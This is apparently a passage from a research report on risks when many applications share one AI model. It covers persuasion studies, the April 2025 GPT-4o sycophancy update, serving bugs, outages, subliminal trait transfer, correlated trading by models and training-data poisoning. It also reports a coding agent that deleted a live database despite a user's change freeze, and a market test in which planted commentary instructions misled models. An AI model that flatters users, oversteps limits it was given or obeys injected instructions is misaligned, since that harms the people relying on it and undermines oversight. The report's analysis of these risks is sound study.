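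The type of test can matter as much as the wording. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues that a model's measured political bias depends on the test used. The study asked several models questions from Swiss referendums in four languages. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same answer in every language, but Mistral's and Llama's answers often changed. Grok and Mistral also rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which looks more like reluctance to change the law than ideology. A single left–right score would not show that shared preference for the status quo.

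An AI assistant can also give writing a cultural slant without stating an opinion about any culture. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which AI suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western norms. Indian participants, for example, described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

### When the assistant has an opinion

Similar outputs matter more if they influence users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts, as judged by 500 other people, moved towards the assistant's position, and so did their answers to a later survey.

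*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how much views moved in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools while an autocomplete tool suggested phrases in favour of testing. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less, so writing with the tool added to the persuasive effect of the arguments.

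The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who used the tool again moved towards the positions it suggested, while the control group's didn't. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced.

Dolan also reports that views shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. This finding is less certain than the main result. People were randomly assigned to the tool but chose whether to accept its suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start.

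Conversation with a model can also change people's minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them truthfully, participants who had received no warning agreed with the belief 1.20 points less on a scale from 0 to 4. That figure probably overstates the model's effect, because the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, and people selected for holding a belief fairly strongly tend to report it a little less strongly the second time even if nobody has argued with them.

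The comparison between groups is more reliable. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their own party reduced the change by 28%, to 0.86 points. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, however, found that warning people about the writing tool's bias made no difference. This may be because people who accept phrases while writing have no opponent to argue with, whereas in DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, the people who had received the strongest warning argued back more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings helped when people classified tissue samples with an AI system that made systematic errors, a task in which the sample itself can show that the AI is wrong.

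These experiments meet the standard Whitney and Becker set when they gave editors an unusual mix of wire stories to see whether the editors would follow it. The researchers changed the model's position or the warning and assigned people at random, so shared taste can't explain the differences between groups. In Jakesch's experiment, the assistant moved people in whichever direction the researchers chose.

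But these experiments can't show how much an ordinary assistant influences people, because a tool that pushes one side of one issue in every suggestion is more slanted than GPT-4o-mini is on most subjects. They also measured views soon after a single session. Months of use might have a larger effect, or people might forget the suggestions by the next day.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that many people using one biased model could shift a whole population's position. As in the earlier example of a hundred newspapers, unrelated slants would mostly cancel out, but small shifts in the same direction would add up.

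### Did forecasters follow the models?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used Metaculus to look for influence outside the laboratory. The website combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast. The outcomes of these events are now known, so both people's and models' errors can be measured.

Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3, although the formula used earlier gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2.

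This correlation is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of all questions turn out yes, and two people who know nothing about them independently pick random probabilities between 20% and 80%. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.89, because both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Spiro cites another study's correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would calculate the same figure for individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

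The second part of the study asked whether people absorbed the models' errors. Spiro chose 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd did move towards what the models would later say (r = 0.20). But it was also learning more about the events, and the models tended to be right. Spiro therefore estimated both influences together:

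change in crowd's forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

Here b measures movement towards the truth, and c measures any extra movement towards the models. The estimate for c was 0.023, so where the models were 10 percentage points above the crowd's earlier forecast, the crowd moved about an extra 0.2 points towards them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

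Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and suggests that about 500 questions would be enough. But the study's own figures imply that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,300 questions. Still, the interval rules out the crowd having moved most of the way to the models' forecasts.

Two features of the design made influence unlikely to appear. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when the models whose influence was being tested didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since the community's average squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when less expert people use current models every day.

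Spiro's third test compared the kinds of question on which people and models overestimated the chance of a yes. Before ChatGPT, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 across five subjects, and both groups overestimated most on technology. People couldn't have copied this pattern from ChatGPT, so the models may have learned it from human writing. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying models. But each correlation is based on only five points, and the change could easily be due to chance. At most, the test shows that people and models can resemble each other without people having copied the models.

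### AI text in newspapers

News organisations already publish AI-written text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used an AI-text detector to check about 186,500 articles that 1,528 newspapers published on their websites between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated.

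Small papers used AI more, much as the outlets with the least money relied most on news agencies. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The gap was narrower when each newspaper counted equally, at 8.5% and 5.0%, so a few large papers with high rates probably published relatively few of the articles. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was under 1%.

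Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it, so readers could seldom tell. In this respect, the newspapers were more like the British papers that almost never credited the Press Association than the Dutch sites that nearly always credited ANP.

Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. But the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write one, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 9.1%. It is less clear what the AI did, because about 43% of the flagged articles mixed human and AI writing, and in some of those a reporter may only have asked a model to polish a draft.

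The study also doesn't show that these newspapers now share a framing. The detector can't identify which model wrote an article, and Russell and colleagues didn't compare the articles' political slant. AI use was most common in weather reports, which offer little room for a political angle, and less common in stories about crime and war.

Opinion pieces may matter more. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Guest contributors, including politicians and business executives, used AI far more than the papers' regular columnists. If a senator uses a model to help write an article, the model could affect many readers who never use it. Russell and colleagues also found AI-written replies in *Dear Annie*, an advice column that many newspapers' websites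 carry, so one model's answer can reach readers across the country.

To find out whether AI changed the framing, researchers would need to measure each newspaper's slant before and after it adopted AI, and compare the change with any change at similar newspapers that hadn't adopted it. They could then test whether newspapers that used the same model became more alike in slant.

### Could a shared model make writing less partisan?

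Shaw found that Wisconsin newspapers became much less partisan as they ran more wire copy. A shared model might have a similar effect if it replaced partisan writing with something more neutral. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 American news articles drawn equally from the left, centre and right. One of the nine, Gemini 3 Pro, also judged whether each summary, including its own, came from the left, centre or right. When the models were told to summarise faithfully, Gemini's judgement matched the original article's label only about 40% of the time, and most of the mismatches were summaries it placed in the centre.

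Gemini, the judge, may be responsible for much of the apparent moderation in the summaries. It was also poor at identifying the political leaning of the original articles, and too often called them centrist. Human readers would have to compare each article with its summary to show that the model had removed the slant.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) concludes that language models make online political discussion more ideologically polarised but soften its emotional tone. The study measured slant by how closely the language of Reddit comments resembled that of liberal or conservative speakers in Congress. This measure agreed only modestly with seven others, so the finding on polarisation may depend on which measure is used.

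On 10 of the 20 issues that Röttger and colleagues compared with voters' views, the models were more extreme than either party's supporters, so a model's default position is not always midway between the parties. For example, Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, but the models wrote against it far more often than for it. As with the wire service, readers of a fiercely partisan paper might still get more balanced coverage, but on those 10 issues readers everywhere would get the same slant.

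A news agency also sent the same report to Republican and Democratic editors, who had to rewrite it if they wanted a partisan version, whereas a model will write one on request. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for left-leaning summaries, Gemini classified 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 95% of Grok 4's as left-leaning. When they asked for right-leaning summaries, it classified 61% and 83% as right-leaning. Two rival newspapers could therefore share a model and still print opposite accounts of the same speech, though the conservative paper might have more trouble getting its version.

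## What happens downstream when a shared model changes or stops?

A change to a shared model can reach one application the same day, another months later and a third never, depending on how each application gets the model. Model developers' accounts show that unintended changes have reached users before the developer understood them. There is much less evidence about how far such changes spread through applications that other companies build.

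### How a change arrives

Suppose the provider of the three hospitals' model releases a new version in March. The first hospital's assistant requests the model by a general name, and the provider decides which version that name refers to. When the provider assigns the name to the new version, the assistant starts using it, even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything. If the provider doesn't announce the switch, the hospital may never find out.

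The second hospital's assistant requests a version with a date in its name. The hospital can test a newer version and switch when the hospital is ready, but only while the provider keeps the old one running. After the provider retires the old version, the assistant must use another or stop working. Customers who would have switched at different times face the same deadline, so a dated version can postpone a simultaneous change but not prevent it.

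The third hospital has downloaded the weights and runs the model on its own computers. A new release changes nothing there until the hospital installs it, which protects it from bad updates but also delays fixes.

| How the application gets the model | When a change reaches it | Can it keep the old version? |
|---|---|---|
| General name | When the provider switches versions | No |
| Dated version | When the customer moves, or at retirement | Until retirement |
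| Downloaded weights | When someone installs new weights, possibly never | Yes |
| Distilled model | Only if its developer trains it again | Yes |

A vendor that stands between the provider and the hospital usually makes this choice, and the hospital may not know which route it chose.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of its model GPT-4o without changing the model's name. OpenAI had already made several major updates under that name, and it didn't announce this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

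The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from the last stage of training, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

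For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer two points higher.

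OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

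Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded positively. ABC similarly called Florida for Gore despite its advisers' doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April.

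The update may not have reached many applications outside OpenAI. The company's account covers only ChatGPT, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, describes the model as a custom GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. A hospital assistant that called another version of GPT-4o would probably not have been affected. The case is therefore good evidence that one unannounced change can affect a huge number of people within days, but weak evidence that such a change would spread through many companies' products.

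### Worse answers from an unchanged model

Other companies' applications were exposed to less dramatic faults later that year. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that a bug worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with more requests affected in the last week. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. The affected services included Anthropic's chat and coding products and its API, through which other companies' software calls its models.

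Willison (2025) treats these as further examples of model-serving bugs, faults in the software that runs a model. An earlier bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Using a dated version does not protect against such bugs, because it fixes the weights but the provider still controls everything else used to run them.

In spring 2026 the pattern was reversed, and Anthropic's coding product got worse while the API did not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes:

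| Change to the product | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's break | 26 March | 10 April |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed that it lowered performance by 3%. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem.

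None of the three faults would have affected a company that called Claude directly. But they also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents, so some may have reached other companies' products through it.

### When the model stops

Outages are easier to notice than changes to a model. On 23 July 2026, some requests to ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex failed or slowed down for six hours and 42 minutes. The outage also affected features that search or download files. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an outside infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system removed network routes that one region needed. After services began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks blocked legitimate traffic and caused a second wave of failures.

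Most outages are partial. OpenAI's June 2025 outage took more than 15 hours to resolve fully, but the company reported that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. Many applications would have failed on some requests and answered others normally.

A second provider, the obvious backup, can fail at the same time as the first. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the rival services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the morning of 3 September 2026, and that some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together.

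The failures spread to applications that relied on the models. The coding tool Cursor confirmed an outage due to the Grok and Claude failures, according to 9to5Google. *AI* (2026), a service notice from Duke University's IT office, covered any application that relied on OpenAI's models.

It is unclear whether the three outages had a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and Grok's developer SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to "impacted compute partners", so at least one other company was using the centre, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages were linked. Google reported no Gemini outage, so a customer relying mainly on Claude would have been better off that morning with Gemini as a backup than with Grok.

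### What counts as value drift

Value drift is an unintended change in what a model favours, tolerates or refuses, as seen in its outputs. The term doesn't assume that the model holds values as a person does.

Most of the faults above don't count as drift. Claude Code's forgetfulness was a loss of ability. A model that has always leaned towards one party hasn't drifted unless the lean changes. If a provider makes its model refuse more medical questions, the change is deliberate, though it may be just as disruptive to a hospital that wasn't told.

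GPT-4o's sycophancy does qualify, because the model became more agreeable at the expense of candour, which OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

Subtler changes in a model's behavior are hard to detect downstream. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends surgery in 30% of comparable cases before an update and 33% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 3,800 cases from each period, which would take more than a year per period at ten cases a day. Giving both versions the same test questions would be faster, but this is possible only while the old version is still available.

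Drift can arise between one version of a provider's model and the next, as it did with GPT-4o, or build up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains one such case, in which its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

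A reward meant to encourage the playful style had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also reused model-written answers as training examples, which could reinforce the pattern. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

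Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A growing preference for surgery could in principle spread from version to version in the same way, but no distinctive word would reveal it.

Fine-tuning can also cause drift by changing the customer's copy while the provider's model stays the same. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave broadly. If a hospital did this to its own assistant, the harm would stay in that hospital, but a vendor that did it to a model used by fifty hospitals would become a shared source of failure.

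### Traits that pass from model to model

A distilled model can acquire a trait its developer never wanted, even if the model it learned from hasn't changed. The simplest way is imitation. For example, a model trained on flattering answers will probably learn to flatter. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger way, which they called subliminal learning.

As Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw away any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller Qwen model, but Cloud and colleagues didn't find it between models that started from different weights.

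A toy example shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Its liking for cats equals the second weight, and its tendency to write the digit 7 equals the sum of both. A developer raises the teacher's second weight to 1, which increases both its liking for cats and its tendency to write 7 to 1. A student with the same design and starting weights is then trained to match the teacher's tendency to write 7. Both weights affect that tendency equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for cats even though its training data never mentions them. But if the student's tendency to write 7 equaled the first weight minus the second, the same training would lower its second weight to −0.5, and it would like cats less.

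Cloud and colleagues derive a similar theoretical result for real networks. Under certain conditions, if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it on any of the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction.

Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals than the original study had, but only under particular conditions. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was fine-tuned on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only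 12.9% with no system prompt. A hospital that wrote its own prompt might never see such a trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested for transfer between unrelated models by training a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo model, which comes from a different developer. The Qwen model's preferences for cats, dogs and tigers all fell below their starting levels.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenge both limits. They found some transfer when they trained all the weights, and also between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, all of which had trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

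| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Without transfer, it would be rare for more than about 4% of students in the last group to exceed the comparison students. The transfer is therefore real, but far weaker than within one model. Most of these models were very small by current standards. In the Pythia family, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student became worse at using language in general.

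The gap between related and unrelated models mostly disappeared when student models were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of on finished text. A company can easily do this with its own models, so a provider's small models may inherit quirks from its large ones more readily than a rival's small models would.

Deleting every mention of a trait from the training data may not stop a student model from learning it. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher model's numbers with random ones that appeared about as often, 40–92% of the transfer remained in small Pythia models. Testing the student for a single trait may also miss others, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together.

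These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, trees and colours. They show that traits can pass between models by a hidden route, usually most strongly when the models are closely related. When a company distils a rival's model, traits that appear openly in the rival's answers are probably a bigger concern than hidden ones.

### Has a whole population of applications drifted?

There seems to be little evidence that values have drifted across many applications at once. The GPT-4o and goblin cases come from one provider's own products, and the distillation experiments were done in laboratories.

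To find such drift, researchers would need to ask a sample of applications the same questions before and after an update, and do the same with similar applications whose model hadn't changed. Many applications would also switch models between the two rounds, since a leading version typically loses half its share of sales within about twelve weeks. A change in the average answer could then mean that one model had drifted or that applications had switched to models with different leanings.

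### Repairing the source

AP's corrections often failed to reach the copies on other websites because each outlet had to apply them by hand. A provider can deliver fixes much more reliably to applications that call its model directly. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, and users didn't have to do anything.

The provider has to notice the fault before it can repair it. OpenAI recognised the flattery within days, but one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs lasted a month, and the goblin habit grew over several months before OpenAI traced its cause. A bad repair would also reach everyone at once unless the provider introduced it in stages.

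A provider can't fix every copy of its model. It can publish better weights, but it can't make anyone install them, just as AP couldn't edit *The Seattle Times*. It may not know who has distilled its model. Customers who stay on an older date-stamped version will keep its faults until they switch versions or the provider retires it.

Fixing a model doesn't correct the answers it has already given. An AP correction at least tells an editor which statement was wrong. Anthropic's 2025 report gave dates and affected models, but a hospital that had used Sonnet 4 throughout August would have had to recheck a month of answers to find the small percentage affected by the bugs. If the assistant had saved a faulty summary in a patient's file, it could retrieve that summary in October and repeat the mistake, even after the model was fixed. An update also couldn't undo an operation that a doctor had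 already performed because of the summary.

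## When could a shared failure become a catastrophe?

Most of the shared failures described so far did limited harm, because someone noticed them while it was still possible to put things right. No failure of a shared AI model seems to have caused a catastrophe, meaning harm so widespread and lasting that society could not soon recover. Five conditions would make one more likely. The television networks' premature call of Florida for Bush in 2000 met some of them:

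| Condition | The call for Bush |
|---|---|
| Wide coverage | Yes: all five networks used VNS |
| One trigger reaches every system at once | Yes: Bush's false lead appeared on every desk's screens |
| Nobody can undo the resulting actions | No: the networks could withdraw the call the same night |
| No working fallback | Partly: AP had a better count, but no network subscribed to it |
| Checkers have the same blind spot | Largely: each desk's analysts checked the same VNS figures |

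These conditions multiply the harm. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one model, and an update makes it recommend a dangerous dose of one drug. If each hospital treats one patient a day with that drug, the model recommends 1,000 wrong doses a day. Pharmacists who work without the model might catch 90% of them, so 100 patients a day would receive the wrong dose. If the pharmacists use software built on the same model and catch only 10%, 900 patients a day receive it. If the hospitals also have no other system to switch to and the fault lasts ten days, the total reaches 9,000 patients.

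Whether anyone can undo a mistake may matter more than how bad it was. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had ordered a freeze on changes. The platform had saved a snapshot, so the data was recovered. Without one, the same mistake could have ruined the company.

### A market full of similar traders

Financial markets could easily meet the first two conditions, because traders in many firms react to the same news and their orders affect the same prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested what might happen if language models did the trading.

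Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Each model traded partly in response to the gap, buying when the price was too low and selling when it was too high. The researchers subtracted that part of the trading and measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

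Ross and colleagues report that pairs of more capable models traded more alike, and that coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Two capable models from different companies traded more alike than two weak models from the same company. They also calculated how much of this remaining behaviour would cancel out in a large crowd of such traders. The remaining behaviour of one model had a variance of 0.021, and the average across an unlimited number of models would still have a variance of 0.010. Averaging any number of these models would therefore reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

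The comparison between companies is weaker than it sounds. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but its 21 pairs cover only seven of them. Only three of those pairs come from the same company, which is too few to show that the company makes no difference. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Weak models may also have matched less because their answers were more random, although averaging five answers per scenario would have reduced this. Most of the models were small and cheap, so the trend may not continue among the strongest current models.

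Trading alike isn't necessarily harmful. In the second part of the study, language models traded a single asset alongside simulated traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The more random traders Ross and colleagues replaced with language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because the models all pushed the price toward it.

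Ross and colleagues then gave every language model eight pieces of market commentary in each round. All eight claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high, and told the models to trade on a lower value. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, a trader who believes the commentary will value the asset at between 84 and 96, and will sell when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of language models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

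This is good evidence that the same similarity can help or harm a market, depending on whether the shared information is true, but weaker evidence that AI would make real markets more dangerous. False commentary can't mislead random traders because they don't read it, but it might have misled human traders too. The commentary also included an instruction, so the test partly measured whether the models followed instructions. Each simulated market used only one language model, so the study didn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better. Ross and colleagues add that real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt to each other.

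Some evidence also suggests that AI would make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a preliminary paper, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people, and the models herded less than people had. This result is compatible with that of Ross and colleagues, who studied traders that reacted alike to the same information, because herding usually means following other traders.

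### What financial regulators expect

Regulators worry mainly about what could happen as firms give AI agents more authority. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the features of AI that could worsen a financial crisis. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few providers and then the use of similar models.

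Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that common technologies and providers were making financial firms more interconnected. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's policy committee thinks markets could suffer even if every agent does what its owner intended. For example, each customer's agent might sensibly move savings out of a bank that looks shaky, and together the agents could empty the bank before anyone had time to respond.

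These warnings are forecasts, and regulators have few measurements to test them. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Central banks are trying to learn more from simulations. In Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) describes as ongoing, language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market.

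The main protection for now is that firms let AI make few important decisions alone. Business Quarter reports that in a British survey published in October 2026, 80% of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Only 22% used agents with "conditional autonomy", and 2% used agents with "broad autonomy". The Bank's committee believes that firms make limited use of agents in functions that the whole financial system depends on. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) also expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk that an agent might go rogue.

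This protection may not last. In a Reuters report by Seers (2026), Breeden said that having a person approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic". Markets would still have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, and many price errors correct themselves. Ross and colleagues recount how trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value in the 2010 Flash Crash. A pause gives people time to discover that a rumour is false, but it can't help a firm that has already gone bankrupt.

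### When one kind of model writes, defends and tests the code

A shared failure could lead to disaster more directly in software, because millions of computers can run the same program. Ghanem considers what would happen if one kind of model wrote the code, guarded it against attack and searched it for weaknesses, roles Ghanem calls builder, defender and breaker.

The argument is that a model may write an insecure pattern because the pattern was common in its training code. If the defender and breaker learned from the same code, the defender will tend to treat the pattern as normal and the breaker will tend not to test for it. So the flaws most likely to reach users are the ones that all three roles overlook.

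Tests that use other people's mistakes can't reveal this problem. Ghanem therefore proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the builder's flaws / miss rate on independently planted flaws

Suppose the defender and the breaker each pass their tests while missing 20% of planted flaws. If the builder then leaves 100 flaws, a company that assumes the two checkers fail independently will expect 4 to get past both. But if both checkers miss the same 60 flaws, each has a miss rate three times higher than in its test, and 15 times as many flaws get through as the company expected.

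Nobody seems to have measured this across all three roles, and Ghanem calls the claim a hypothesis. The best evidence for it comes from the studies described earlier, in which programs by different models failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. But the failures need not overlap completely. When Ron and colleagues grouped their agent-written programs in threes and had each group vote, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

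AI can also be very good at finding flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws with no human help, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. But these results don't measure how well a model finds the kinds of flaw it tends to write.

An attacker could also create a shared blind spot deliberately. Ghanem cites research showing that someone can, at modest cost, plant harmful examples in the huge public datasets that models learn from. If the builder, defender and breaker all learned from the same poisoned examples, a single attack could introduce a weakness and hide it from the checks.

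The most reliable safeguard against a software disaster is probably a check that doesn't come from a language model. A memory sanitiser, for instance, watches a running program and reports when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It applies the same fixed rule whoever wrote the code. Such tools detect only the kinds of flaw they were designed for. If the specification lets every employee read every patient's file, the program can pass all these checks and still do harm.

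### A flaw under most of the web

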